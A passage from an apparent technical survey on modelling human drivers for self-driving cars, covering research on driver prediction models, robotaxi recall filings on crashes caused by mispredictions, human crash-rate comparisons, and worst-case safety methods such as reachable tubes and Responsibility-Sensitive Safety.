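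In this case, correcting the driver model without lengthening the planner's horizon would make the result worse. Swamy and colleagues warn that in other settings, the errors from wrong predictions and a short horizon could compound instead of offsetting each other. They expect black-box models to perform better in general once they have enough of the right data. The study's reward also counts it as a success when the car merges aggressively in front of a driver who is trying to stay ahead, which few engineers would want on a real road.

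The researchers also tested models trained on the original driver against the changed drivers, without retraining. The reward-based model generally transferred better. The slower drivers produced situations unlike the network's training data, and its predictions became poor. Neither model's performance dropped with the lane-predicting and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behaved much like the original.

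### A reward-based model compared with recorded drivers

Most of Swamy and colleagues' changed drivers are variations on the formula the learner assumes, but real drivers may differ from it much more. *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2022) tested this by rebuilding the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' best-response planner and comparing it with drone recordings of German highways.

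The study used 5,581 lane changes to the left and excluded those to the right, because German drivers have to keep right when they can and the model has no feature for that rule. It fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change. The fitting failed in 41% of cases, apparently because the recorded driving was best explained by a driver who liked to deviate from their desired speed.

For the remaining 3,279, they put a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the real driver's starting position and gave it the true future paths of the surrounding cars. The model only had to reproduce the manoeuvre that its weights came from. This is what the simulated drivers did:

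| Behaviour | Share of simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Those that changed lane were on average 0.85 seconds behind the car in front as they crossed the line, compared with 1.05 seconds for real drivers, and were closing the gap more than twice as fast relative to the gap's length. Those that stayed in lane tailgated the car in front, whereas real drivers let the gap vary around a distance they prefer.

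Many of the collisions come from the feature for avoiding other cars, which depends on distance alone. Suppose a driver pulls out to overtake and passes close to a car in the left lane. Fitting the reward to this driving gives closeness a low weight, because the model has no other way to account for the close pass. The weight is still high enough to keep the simulated driver out of the left lane, where the other car is, but too low to make it brake for the slower car ahead, so it runs into that car. Siebinga and colleagues argue that hand-picked weights would mainly have mistimed the lane change rather than caused a crash.

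They conclude that more data would not solve this, and recommend replacing distance with a measure such as time to collision, which accounts for speed. The short planning horizon may also explain part of the failure. The simulated drivers planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead, while the benefits of overtaking a truck take longer to appear. The researchers left longer horizons to future work.

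The study also did not connect the model to a planner, so it did not measure how much the model's errors would affect a self-driving car's decisions. Falsely predicted tailgating makes other drivers seem more aggressive than they are, which could make the self-driving car too cautious. But the car may also speed up just as another driver pulls out, if the model predicted that the driver would stay in lane.

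Siebinga's doctoral thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (2024), questioned the assumption that drivers optimise at all. In an experiment, pairs of people controlled the speeds of two merging cars in a shared simulator. The drivers held their acceleration constant for a while, then changed it, instead of adjusting it continuously. Who merged first depended mostly on the cars' starting positions and speeds, not on differences between the drivers.

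If this holds on real roads, a planner could predict the outcome of many merges without knowing much about the other driver. But in the recorded highway traffic in the same thesis, drivers in similar situations differed in which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. The experiment was also very simple, with two cars, a view from above and no steering.

Siebinga's alternative model gives each driver a plan and a belief about what the other will do. Each driver changes their plan only when the perceived risk passes a personal threshold. The model reproduced who went first, the gaps between the cars, and misunderstandings in which both drivers initially did the same thing. Its design drew on the same experiment, so the model still needs testing on other merges and with more cars.

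### How much accuracy a situation needs

An accurate driver model may be worth its computing cost for only a few seconds of a trip. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated ego vehicle three driver models to switch between:

| Driver model | Relative planning time |
|---|---|
| The driver keeps a constant speed and heading | 1 |
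| The driver maximises a reward, expecting the ego vehicle to keep a constant velocity | about 2 |
| The driver responds optimally to the ego vehicle's plan | about 4 |

The ego vehicle switches to the most expensive model when

estimated gain in reward > λ × extra planning time

where λ is the price that engineers put on computing time. Planning with every model to find the gain would defeat the purpose, so the software estimates it. It starts from the plan it made with the cheap model and takes the driver's latest real action as a stand-in for what the best model would have predicted. It then uses a quadratic approximation of the reward to estimate how much its next action would change and what the change would be worth. If the prediction hardly affects the plan, the estimated gain is small, however wrong the cheap model may be.

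The researchers ran each of three scenarios from 30 starting positions. At a bottleneck between traffic cones, the constant-speed model often wrongly predicted who would go first, while the reward-maximising model was enough to get through safely. When the ego vehicle had to merge into a gap that was too small, only the most computationally demanding model predicted that the driver behind would make room, but it had no advantage before or after the merge. In the third scenario, another driver wanted to enter the ego vehicle's lane, and only that model reliably predicted that moving forward or back would let them in.

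Switching earned nearly as much reward as the best model in the first two scenarios, with much less computation. A high λ delayed the switch, which lowered the reward in the merge and lowered it further when the ego vehicle had to let another driver in. The estimate covers only one step, so it can miss the value of preparing early. A real car would need to switch before the driver model's error matters.

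The study measures how much the driver model's complexity matters, but not how accurately any of the models predicts real people's driving. The model that needs the most computation comes from the same best-response planner that crashed so often in the Delft test.

### Better predictions and better driving

Researchers usually rank predictors by the distance between predicted and recorded paths, a measure that can miss collisions, as it did with the cloned drivers. The recording also stays the same whatever the predictor outputs, but in a real car the prediction changes the plan, which changes what happens next. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls this difference the "dynamics gap".

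Several tests from 2025 and 2026 therefore connect predictors to planners and measure the resulting driving. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) used 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path conflicted with another road user's. One planner used only the most likely prediction for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared different plans for different predictions but kept their first moments identical so that it could choose between them later. The table shows some of the results. The error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths.

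| Predictor | Error | Collisions, single prediction | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MotionTransformer | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MotionTransformer, 86% smaller | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.52 m | 18% | 4% |

With only 50 scenes, each collision adds 2 percentage points to the collision rate, so the differences between predictors are mostly too small to interpret. The difference between planners is clearer, since the contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, though it drove 0.5 to 1.5 m/s slower. The simpler planner had six collisions even with perfect predictions, perhaps partly because it treats distance from other cars as a preference and not as a hard limit.

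Accuracy mattered up to a point. On an overall driving score from 0 to 1, the contingency planner got 0.75 with simple extrapolation and 0.79 to 0.85 with the learned predictors. The small MotionTransformer scored highest, although it was not the most accurate predictor. Stable predictions also mattered, especially for the simpler planner. When the most likely prediction jumped between manoeuvres from one moment to the next, the ego vehicle drove jerkily.

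The other cars in this test replayed their recorded paths, so modeling how drivers react to the ego vehicle gave a predictor no advantage. Simulated drivers that do react can be unrealistic, so a predictor trained on people can forecast them badly. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that a learned predictor forecast IDM-controlled cars less accurately over 0.1 seconds than a constant-speed assumption did.

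*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) ran one planner with three learned predictors on 9,059 recorded scenes. Prediction accuracy had almost no correlation with collisions and a negative correlation with overall driving performance, between −0.34 and −0.42, so the planner tended to score worse in scenes where the predictions were better. These correlations compare scenes, so they don't mean that improving a predictor makes driving worse. Slow traffic, for example, is easy to predict but leaves little room for progress.

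Da and colleagues propose a measure that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predictions in critical ones. It correlated positively with driving performance for all three predictors, at 0.18 to 0.27. These correlations are an improvement, but the measure is still a weak guide for choosing a predictor.

The same mismatch affects the self-driving car's own plans. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares one network's plans with the path a human driver took. The plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median distance of 1.2 metres) than in completed runs (2.0 metres).

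Prediction still matters. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read other cars' future positions from the internal values of driving networks. Before collisions, the signal for the other car involved became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The researchers then altered the internal values, either to correct a wrong prediction or to make the network predict another car in the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle's plan, which they also read from internal values, changed in about 60% of 181 cases across three networks. Only 34 of those cases involved correcting a mistake, and the researchers did not test the altered plans by driving them in the simulator. Some plans were also sound even though the prediction was wrong.

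In a November 2026 test, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* replaced the planner in UniAD, a network that handles perception, prediction and planning, with a textbook one. In scenes with a stationary car in the way, the average driving score rose from 26.6 to 45.4. In scenes where another car steered at the ego vehicle, the score went from 13.9 to 12.9, which is within the margin of error. UniAD did not predict that the other car would turn towards the ego vehicle, and the textbook planner could not make up for that, so whether the cars collided depended on timing. In the cases where the score fell the most, the ego vehicle drove faster with UniAD's own planner and had already passed when the other car arrived. With the textbook planner it drove more slowly and was hit.

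## Crashes in which a self-driving car mispredicted another vehicle

Wrong predictions have also caused crashes on public roads, and U.S. recall filings describe several of them. A company that recalls a vehicle or its software must report the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a robotaxi company, the remedy is usually a software update that it has already installed. The companies supply the explanations, so most of the causes below are their own findings.

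### Misjudged intentions

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car hit the side of a public bus in Mountain View, California, while trying to merge in front of it. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) described it as apparently the first crash that one of the company's cars had caused during testing. In a statement quoted by The Robot Report, Google said the crash happened because its test driver believed the bus would slow or stop to let the car in, while the bus driver probably assumed the car would stay put. The car was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google at fault for its self-driving car crash?* The crash damaged the car's fender, wheel and a sensor, and injured nobody.

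The merge was safe only if the bus driver yielded. The trained person in the driver's seat also expected the bus to yield, so people can make this mistake too.

On 8 April 2025, a car in Las Vegas was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The car stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. No one was injured.

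Zoox's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" and limits the problem to speeds above 40 mph. The filing does not explain the limit, but braking distance is a likely reason. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph. At the lower speed, a planner that replans many times a second has more time to detect that the other car has stopped.

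Slowing down was sensible whether the other car stopped or kept going, but steering right made sense only if it kept going. That would have been a reason for a contingency planner, which prepares for several predictions at once, to brake first and steer later, unless the predictor gave almost no probability to the other car stopping.

Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it resumed service in areas where speeds stay below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated the software on every vehicle it was using on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

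In the third case, on 3 June 2022, the other driver was breaking the law. A robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. A car was coming towards it at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise explained that its software predicted the car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard in the junction, and the other car went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side. In *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, McFarland reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

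Cruise defended the prediction in a fuller version of the filing, NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). It argued that the other car's lane "reasonably indicated" a right turn and cited a police report that found the other driver most at fault.

The car's speed, however, was evidence that it would go straight, unless it was already braking hard. On a city corner with a radius of 10 metres, a turn at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², more than three times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to about 20 mph before turning. Cruise did not report how far away the car was or whether it was slowing, so it is hard to judge how early the software could have predicted that it would go straight.

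A safety feature called the reflexive planner, which was meant to prevent severe frontal collisions, triggered the braking. It acted on the same wrong prediction and stopped the robotaxi where the other car was about to go. Emergency stops are therefore not always safe when it is unclear what another driver will do.

Cruise temporarily disabled these left turns and reduced its service area. An update on 6 July improved the software's predictions, and Cruise determined that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The company told NHTSA that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic.

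### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

Some vehicles are hard to predict because of how they are built or towed. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi detected both sections at first, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one, and the bus began to slow down.

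According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section of the bus was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The software kept this assumption even as the bus slowed, and braked too late. The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* reports that the robotaxi hit the back of the bus at 10 mph. Cruise's chief executive accepted that the bus had behaved reasonably and predictably.

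A much simpler model, such as IDM, would probably have done better because it would have braked for the visible back of the bus as the gap closed. Cruise's software also used knowledge of how the bus's two sections move together, which became harmful once one section was out of sight.

Cruise had also introduced the fault only ten weeks before the crash, in a software release on 12 January. It removed the fault from all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. When a fleet's driver model changes, the miles it drove safely before the change are weaker evidence about the new model.

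On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck as a tow truck pulled it backwards along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up behind the pickup in that lane and hit it with the car's front left side. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed. Neither Waymo car had riders, and nobody was injured.

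Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo did not disclose what motion the software had expected. Most vehicles travel roughly in the direction their wheels and body point, and a predictor that relied on this would mispredict the pickup's path for as long as the pickup was in view.

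The second collision shows a risk of running the same driver model in every car of a fleet. If one car mispredicts a situation, the next is likely to make the same mistake, which is mostly not the case with individual human drivers. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collision and finished on 12 January 2024, after updating 444 vehicles.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

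A wrong prediction can also make a car brake when it should have kept going, which endangers whoever is behind. On 28 April 2024 in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox test vehicle and crossed from the left side of its lane to the right. According to a chronology published by NHTSA, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard. The motorcycle ran into the back of the vehicle.

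Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcycle had hit a Zoox vehicle that braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes this fault as an overcautious reaction to a cyclist in or near a crosswalk just after the light turns green. Such a reaction could come from a bad prediction or too large a safety margin. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Zoox's braking, it counted four crashes and three injuries.

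Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 for a similar problem, after an investigation that began with three rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes of the unexpected braking: mispredicting the path of a vehicle close behind, sensing less precisely at short range, and reacting mistakenly to something ahead. Cruise updated the cars' perception, prediction and planning. The filing does not give a cause for each collision, so misprediction is only a possible explanation for any of them. Cruise also gave NHTSA data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

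### Which kinds of model error these were

The companies' descriptions are short, so matching them to the four kinds of model error takes some inference.

| Crash | Closest kind of error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus | Wrong parameters | Some bus drivers let cars in, but the expected chance of yielding was too high |
| Cruise and the speeding car | Wrong parameters or a misspecified model | Depends on whether the model allowed for drivers who ignore lane markings |
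| Cruise and the articulated bus | Misspecified model | The hidden front section kept moving in the model whatever the rear section did |
| Waymo and the towed pickup | Misspecified model or covariate shift | Depends on whether a built-in assumption failed or a network lacked examples of such a tow |
| Zoox and the car at the driveway | Wrong parameters | The model could presumably represent a car that stops, but gave this too little probability |
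| Zoox and the motorcycle | Unclear | The chronology gives the wrong expectation but not its source |

Investigators cannot attribute any of these crashes to a planner that exploits errors in its model. To do so, they would need the plans the software rejected and the value it predicted for each.

### Crashes and violations with other causes

Many crashes involving self-driving cars have little to do with prediction. On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving vehicle hit a Waymo car that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, the impact pushed the car into a second Waymo in the next lane and into the vehicle behind. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating, but a stopped car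 with vehicles behind and beside it has almost no room to avoid a crash, even if it predicts the other vehicle's path perfectly.

A self-driving car can also predict traffic correctly and still break a traffic law. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then started moving again while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. By law, a car must wait even if its software predicts the bus's motion correctly, because children may be crossing.

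Other recent recalls concern different failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 62 occasions on which Zoox vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily, without a collision. Zoox's explanations included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route. Two other recalls concern hazards that are not road users: flooded roads for Waymo (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*) and heavy smoke for Zoox (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* covers a June 2026 collision that led to no finding of a failure by the Waymo car, which was waiting at a red light when a speeding SUV hit it.

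Construction zones have had the largest consequences for Waymo's service. The company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) in July because its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three more cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Six days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

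The state also cited a less clear-cut incident, in which a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. Software could predict the patrol cars' paths accurately and still fail to detect that nobody is supposed to pass them.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo itself compiles the most detailed comparison with human drivers, using the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

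| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. In total, the cars had about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 expected from the benchmark.

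The largest difference for crashes between vehicles is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries against an expected 404. Predicting other drivers matters a great deal at intersections, so Waymo's cars probably don't often make dangerous mistakes about who will yield. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. This category includes both crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle and crashes in which it was hit, so the figures can't be used to determine how many followed unnecessary braking.

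The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo raises the benchmark for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment does not affect the other two rows. The benchmark excludes freeways, so it gives no direct evidence about the driving that California restricted. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system.

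These rates are a poor measure of misprediction. The two collisions with the towed pickup would not appear in the table, because they caused no injuries and were too gentle to set off airbags. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as one in which the car pulled out because of a wrong prediction and another driver swerved into a third vehicle. The figures cover only Waymo, so they provide no evidence about Zoox or Cruise.

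### What public reports leave out

Readers can usually reconstruct from these filings where the vehicles went, but not what the software computed. Zoox said its prediction was too confident but did not publish the probability. If the software gave the car at the driveway a 99.9% chance of continuing, the predictor was badly wrong. If it gave an 80% chance, the prediction may have been reasonable and the planner may have taken too much risk. These faults need different repairs, and the filing is consistent with either.

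The companies describe their repairs just as briefly. Zoox reported "a software update to address the issues identified above", and Waymo reported a new release containing the remedy. Neither company disclosed whether it had changed a rule, retrained a network or increased a safety margin, so outsiders can't tell whether the fix covers only the situation that led to the crash or also similar ones, such as a car creeping out of a side street instead of a driveway.

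Ordinary crash reports contain even less about prediction. In the June 2026 report on the SUV, Waymo described both vehicles' movements and confirmed that the self-driving system was engaged. The public version hides the exact date and street names, and doesn't include what the software expected the SUV to do.

The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how often prediction fails. Cruise filed its 2022 report after NHTSA suggested it. Zoox had argued that neither of its braking problems was a defect, and filed partly in response to the agency's position. When another driver brakes in time to make up for a wrong prediction, there may be no crash to report. A company could find such cases in its own logs if it stores the predictions alongside what the other drivers did next.

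## Detecting a poor fit and falling back on worst-case assumptions

A self-driving car can also check its predictions against what other drivers do while it is on the road, and drive more cautiously when the predictions are wrong. It then needs a way to stay safe that does not depend on those predictions. Cruise's emergency planner had no such fallback in 2022, when it acted on the software's wrong prediction and stopped the robotaxi in the other car's path. The most cautious fallback is to make no prediction and assume the other driver will try to cause a collision.

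### The worst case as a game

Engineers calculate this worst case as a game. The ego vehicle tries to keep the smallest distance between the two cars as large as possible, and the other driver tries to make it as small as possible. Each can steer, accelerate and brake within set limits, and the driver can respond instantly to whatever the ego vehicle does. For a situation x, the outcome of the game is

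V(x) = the smallest clearance over the next T seconds if both play as well as they can

The driver can force a collision from any situation x where V(x) is zero or less. These situations make up the *backward reachable tube*. The calculation starts from situations in which the cars are touching and works backwards in time, adding every situation from which the driver could force the cars into one already in the set.

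Tian and colleagues describe each situation with five numbers: the other car's relative position (two numbers), its relative heading, and both cars' speeds. Each extra number multiplies the computation needed, so researchers usually calculate the tube in advance for a single pair of cars, and the software looks up the result while driving. A *safety monitor* leaves the planner in charge until the car reaches the edge of the tube, then takes over and steers or brakes in whatever way keeps V highest.

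Unlike a simple range of possible positions for the other car, the tube accounts for the ego vehicle's own reactions. *DualShield* (2026) gives this as a reason for using worst-case tubes around human drivers, since the guarantee is less restrictive than one that assumes nobody reacts.

Even so, the tube is often too large for ordinary traffic. Suppose a driver in the next lane can swerve sideways at up to 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle can move away at up to 3 m/s². Leaving braking aside, the gap can shrink by ½ × (4 − 3) × 2² = 2 metres in two seconds, so any car less than 2 metres to the side is inside a two-second tube. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane, are only 1.8 metres apart, so the monitor would intervene whenever another car drew level. If the assumed limit on the other driver's swerve were 3 m/s² instead, the ego vehicle could move away just as fast,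 and the monitor would not need to intervene.

The size of the tube therefore depends heavily on what the engineers assume the other driver might do. They can set limits on reasonable behaviour by hand, learn them from recordings, or have the car adjust them for each driver during the encounter.

### Written limits on reasonable driving

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out such limits for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They point out that a car surrounded by others cannot rule out a collision, and that avoiding such situations would mean "staying in the parking lot". Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

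RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not take the right of way when others do not give it, and it must be careful where it cannot see well. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it has to do so. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap to the car in front is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

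Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max throughout. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again. A collision can only follow an unsafe gap, and braking this way prevents the collision, so a car that follows the rule never hits the one in front.

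In an example with invented values, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b_min = 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the safe gap is 22 metres. If it might brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 27 metres. With no limit on its braking, the gap is 47 metres, because the rear car has to allow for the front car stopping instantly.

The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_max. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap may need 5 metres more if the car in front brakes at 10 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the values, since the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, gives an extreme example of what the rules don't cover, which is that a comet could hit the car in front and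 stop it instantly.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the model, including the rule for two cars heading towards each other, which requires both to brake. The limits do not adapt to the driver, so a car that has just swerved twice gets the same allowance as one that has held its lane for ten minutes.

### Limits learned from recorded driving

Researchers can also use observed driving to set the limits on where a car might go. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) cites Volvo's City Safety as a successful product based on reachable positions. City Safety looked only half a second ahead and worked only below 35 mph, because at higher speeds the set of reachable positions became too large to be useful.

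They recorded 1,000 lane changes by ten people in a simulator. For each manoeuvre, they calculated the smallest area that contains a chosen share of the recorded paths, which they call an *empirical reachable set*. They then measured how many new paths stayed inside it, and how much smaller it was than a generic set based on the car's current speed:

| Recorded paths kept | Lane keeping: new paths inside | Lane keeping: reduction in area | Lane changing: new paths inside | Lane changing: reduction in area |
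|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 64% | 84% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 72% | 68% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% | 79% | 66% | 51% |
| 50% | 31% | 91% | 48% | 75% |

Leaving out the most unusual tenth of the lane-keeping paths made the set only slightly smaller, but more than a quarter of new paths then went outside it. Most did not go far outside, and the average error, which adds up the distance outside the set along each path, rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 metres. For lane changes, the average error rose from 1.0 to 1.5 metres, which is enough to matter beside another car.

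The method also tends to discard the paths that a car in the next lane needs protection from. Sideways movement adds the most area, so it discards paths with extreme steering first.

Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, put learned limits inside the worst-case game. They assume that sensible drivers avoid situations from which they could not escape, so a driver closes in on another car more slowly as the gap shrinks. In simplified form, the limit is

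closing speed ≤ p × gap

If p is 0.5 per second, the limit on closing speed is 10 m/s for a driver 20 metres away and 2 m/s for one 4 metres away. The researchers learned the equivalent of p from recordings of collision-free driving, using a *control barrier function*, which is positive where the car is safe and rules out controls that would make it negative. In the game, the other driver still tries to collide, but must leave the ego vehicle some way to stay within the limit.

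With a two-second horizon and speeds of 15 to 30 m/s, the ordinary worst-case tube covered 10.9% of the situations the researchers checked. With the learned limits, about an eighth of those counted as safe. In their example, the unsafe region became much narrower at the sides, so a car driving alongside in its own lane was no longer treated as a threat.

The learned limits made almost no difference in the tightest real situations. In recordings from US Highway 101, which contain no collisions, the lowest value of V was −0.38 with the ordinary tube and −0.37 with the learned limits, so both methods classified some uneventful driving as unsafe. A method that assumed both cars would brake hard in a straight line, as some companies' safety rules do, classified none of it as unsafe. Leung and colleagues consider that method the most optimistic they tested. The recordings cannot show which method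 is right, because a situation can be dangerous without ending in a crash.

The guarantee lapses when a driver exceeds the learned limits. Leung and colleagues accept this and suggest adding a separate detector for unusual behaviour.

### Model confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had already built a detector of this kind, using the β in the noisy-rational model. Researchers usually interpret β as how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as how well the model currently explains the person's behavior. If someone sensibly walks around a puddle that the robot has not detected, the model will explain the movement poorly, and the robot can become more careful without identifying the reason.

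An encounter is usually too short for the robot to learn a new reward, but it can still estimate β, which is a single number. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten candidate values were enough. The robot assigns a probability to each value and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every movement it observes.

Suppose a driver can yield, hold speed or accelerate, with modelled rewards of 0, −1 and −2 respectively. The ego vehicle assigns equal probability to two values of β, 0.1 and 3. It then observes the driver accelerate.

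| Action | Probability if β = 0.1 | Probability if β = 3 | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 36.7% | 95.0% | 66% | 37% |
| Hold speed | 33.2% | 4.7% | 19% | 33% |
| Accelerate | 30.1% | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

Accelerating is almost 130 times as likely with β = 0.1 as with β = 3, so a single acceleration lowers the probability of β = 3 from 50% to 0.8%. The chance that the driver accelerates next time rises from 15% to 30%. Confidence takes longer to recover, because yielding is fairly likely under both values. The driver would have to yield six times in a row to bring the probability of β = 3 back above 50%.

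A low β makes the predictions vaguer, but it does not account for hostile drivers. A driver determined to block the ego vehicle is more dangerous than one who acts at random.

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea with a drone and pedestrians, not cars. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter that had to cross the same space. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of β = 0.05 (hardly any confidence) and β = 10 (high confidence). They also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

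When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive version generally kept further away from them than either fixed version did, and arrived sooner. In the third layout, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

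These results support adapting β, but they are limited evidence of how well it would work in traffic. The planner moved the drone at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the drone could hover. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the model assumed they would not. The paper also derives a limit on collision probability from these predictions and the drone's tracking error.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) extends the method by updating the belief about β and the person's goal together. It approximates the predictions by sampling on a graphics processor, which makes them fast enough to use while the robot moves.

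### A tube that adapts to the driver

A model of people who ignore the robot fits badly at a merge, where a driver who makes room is reacting to the ego vehicle. Tian and colleagues therefore combined model confidence with their model of leaders and followers in 2021, and used the result to set the limits in the worst-case game:

1. The software keeps a belief over six combinations: the driver leads or follows, and β is 0.1, 1 or 20. It updates the belief by comparing the driver's last two seconds of movement with what each combination predicts.
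2. It generates a set of paths the driver might take over the next two seconds and uses the belief to give each path a probability.
3. It discards every path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and turning in the remaining paths, and looks up a tube that it calculated in advance for those limits.

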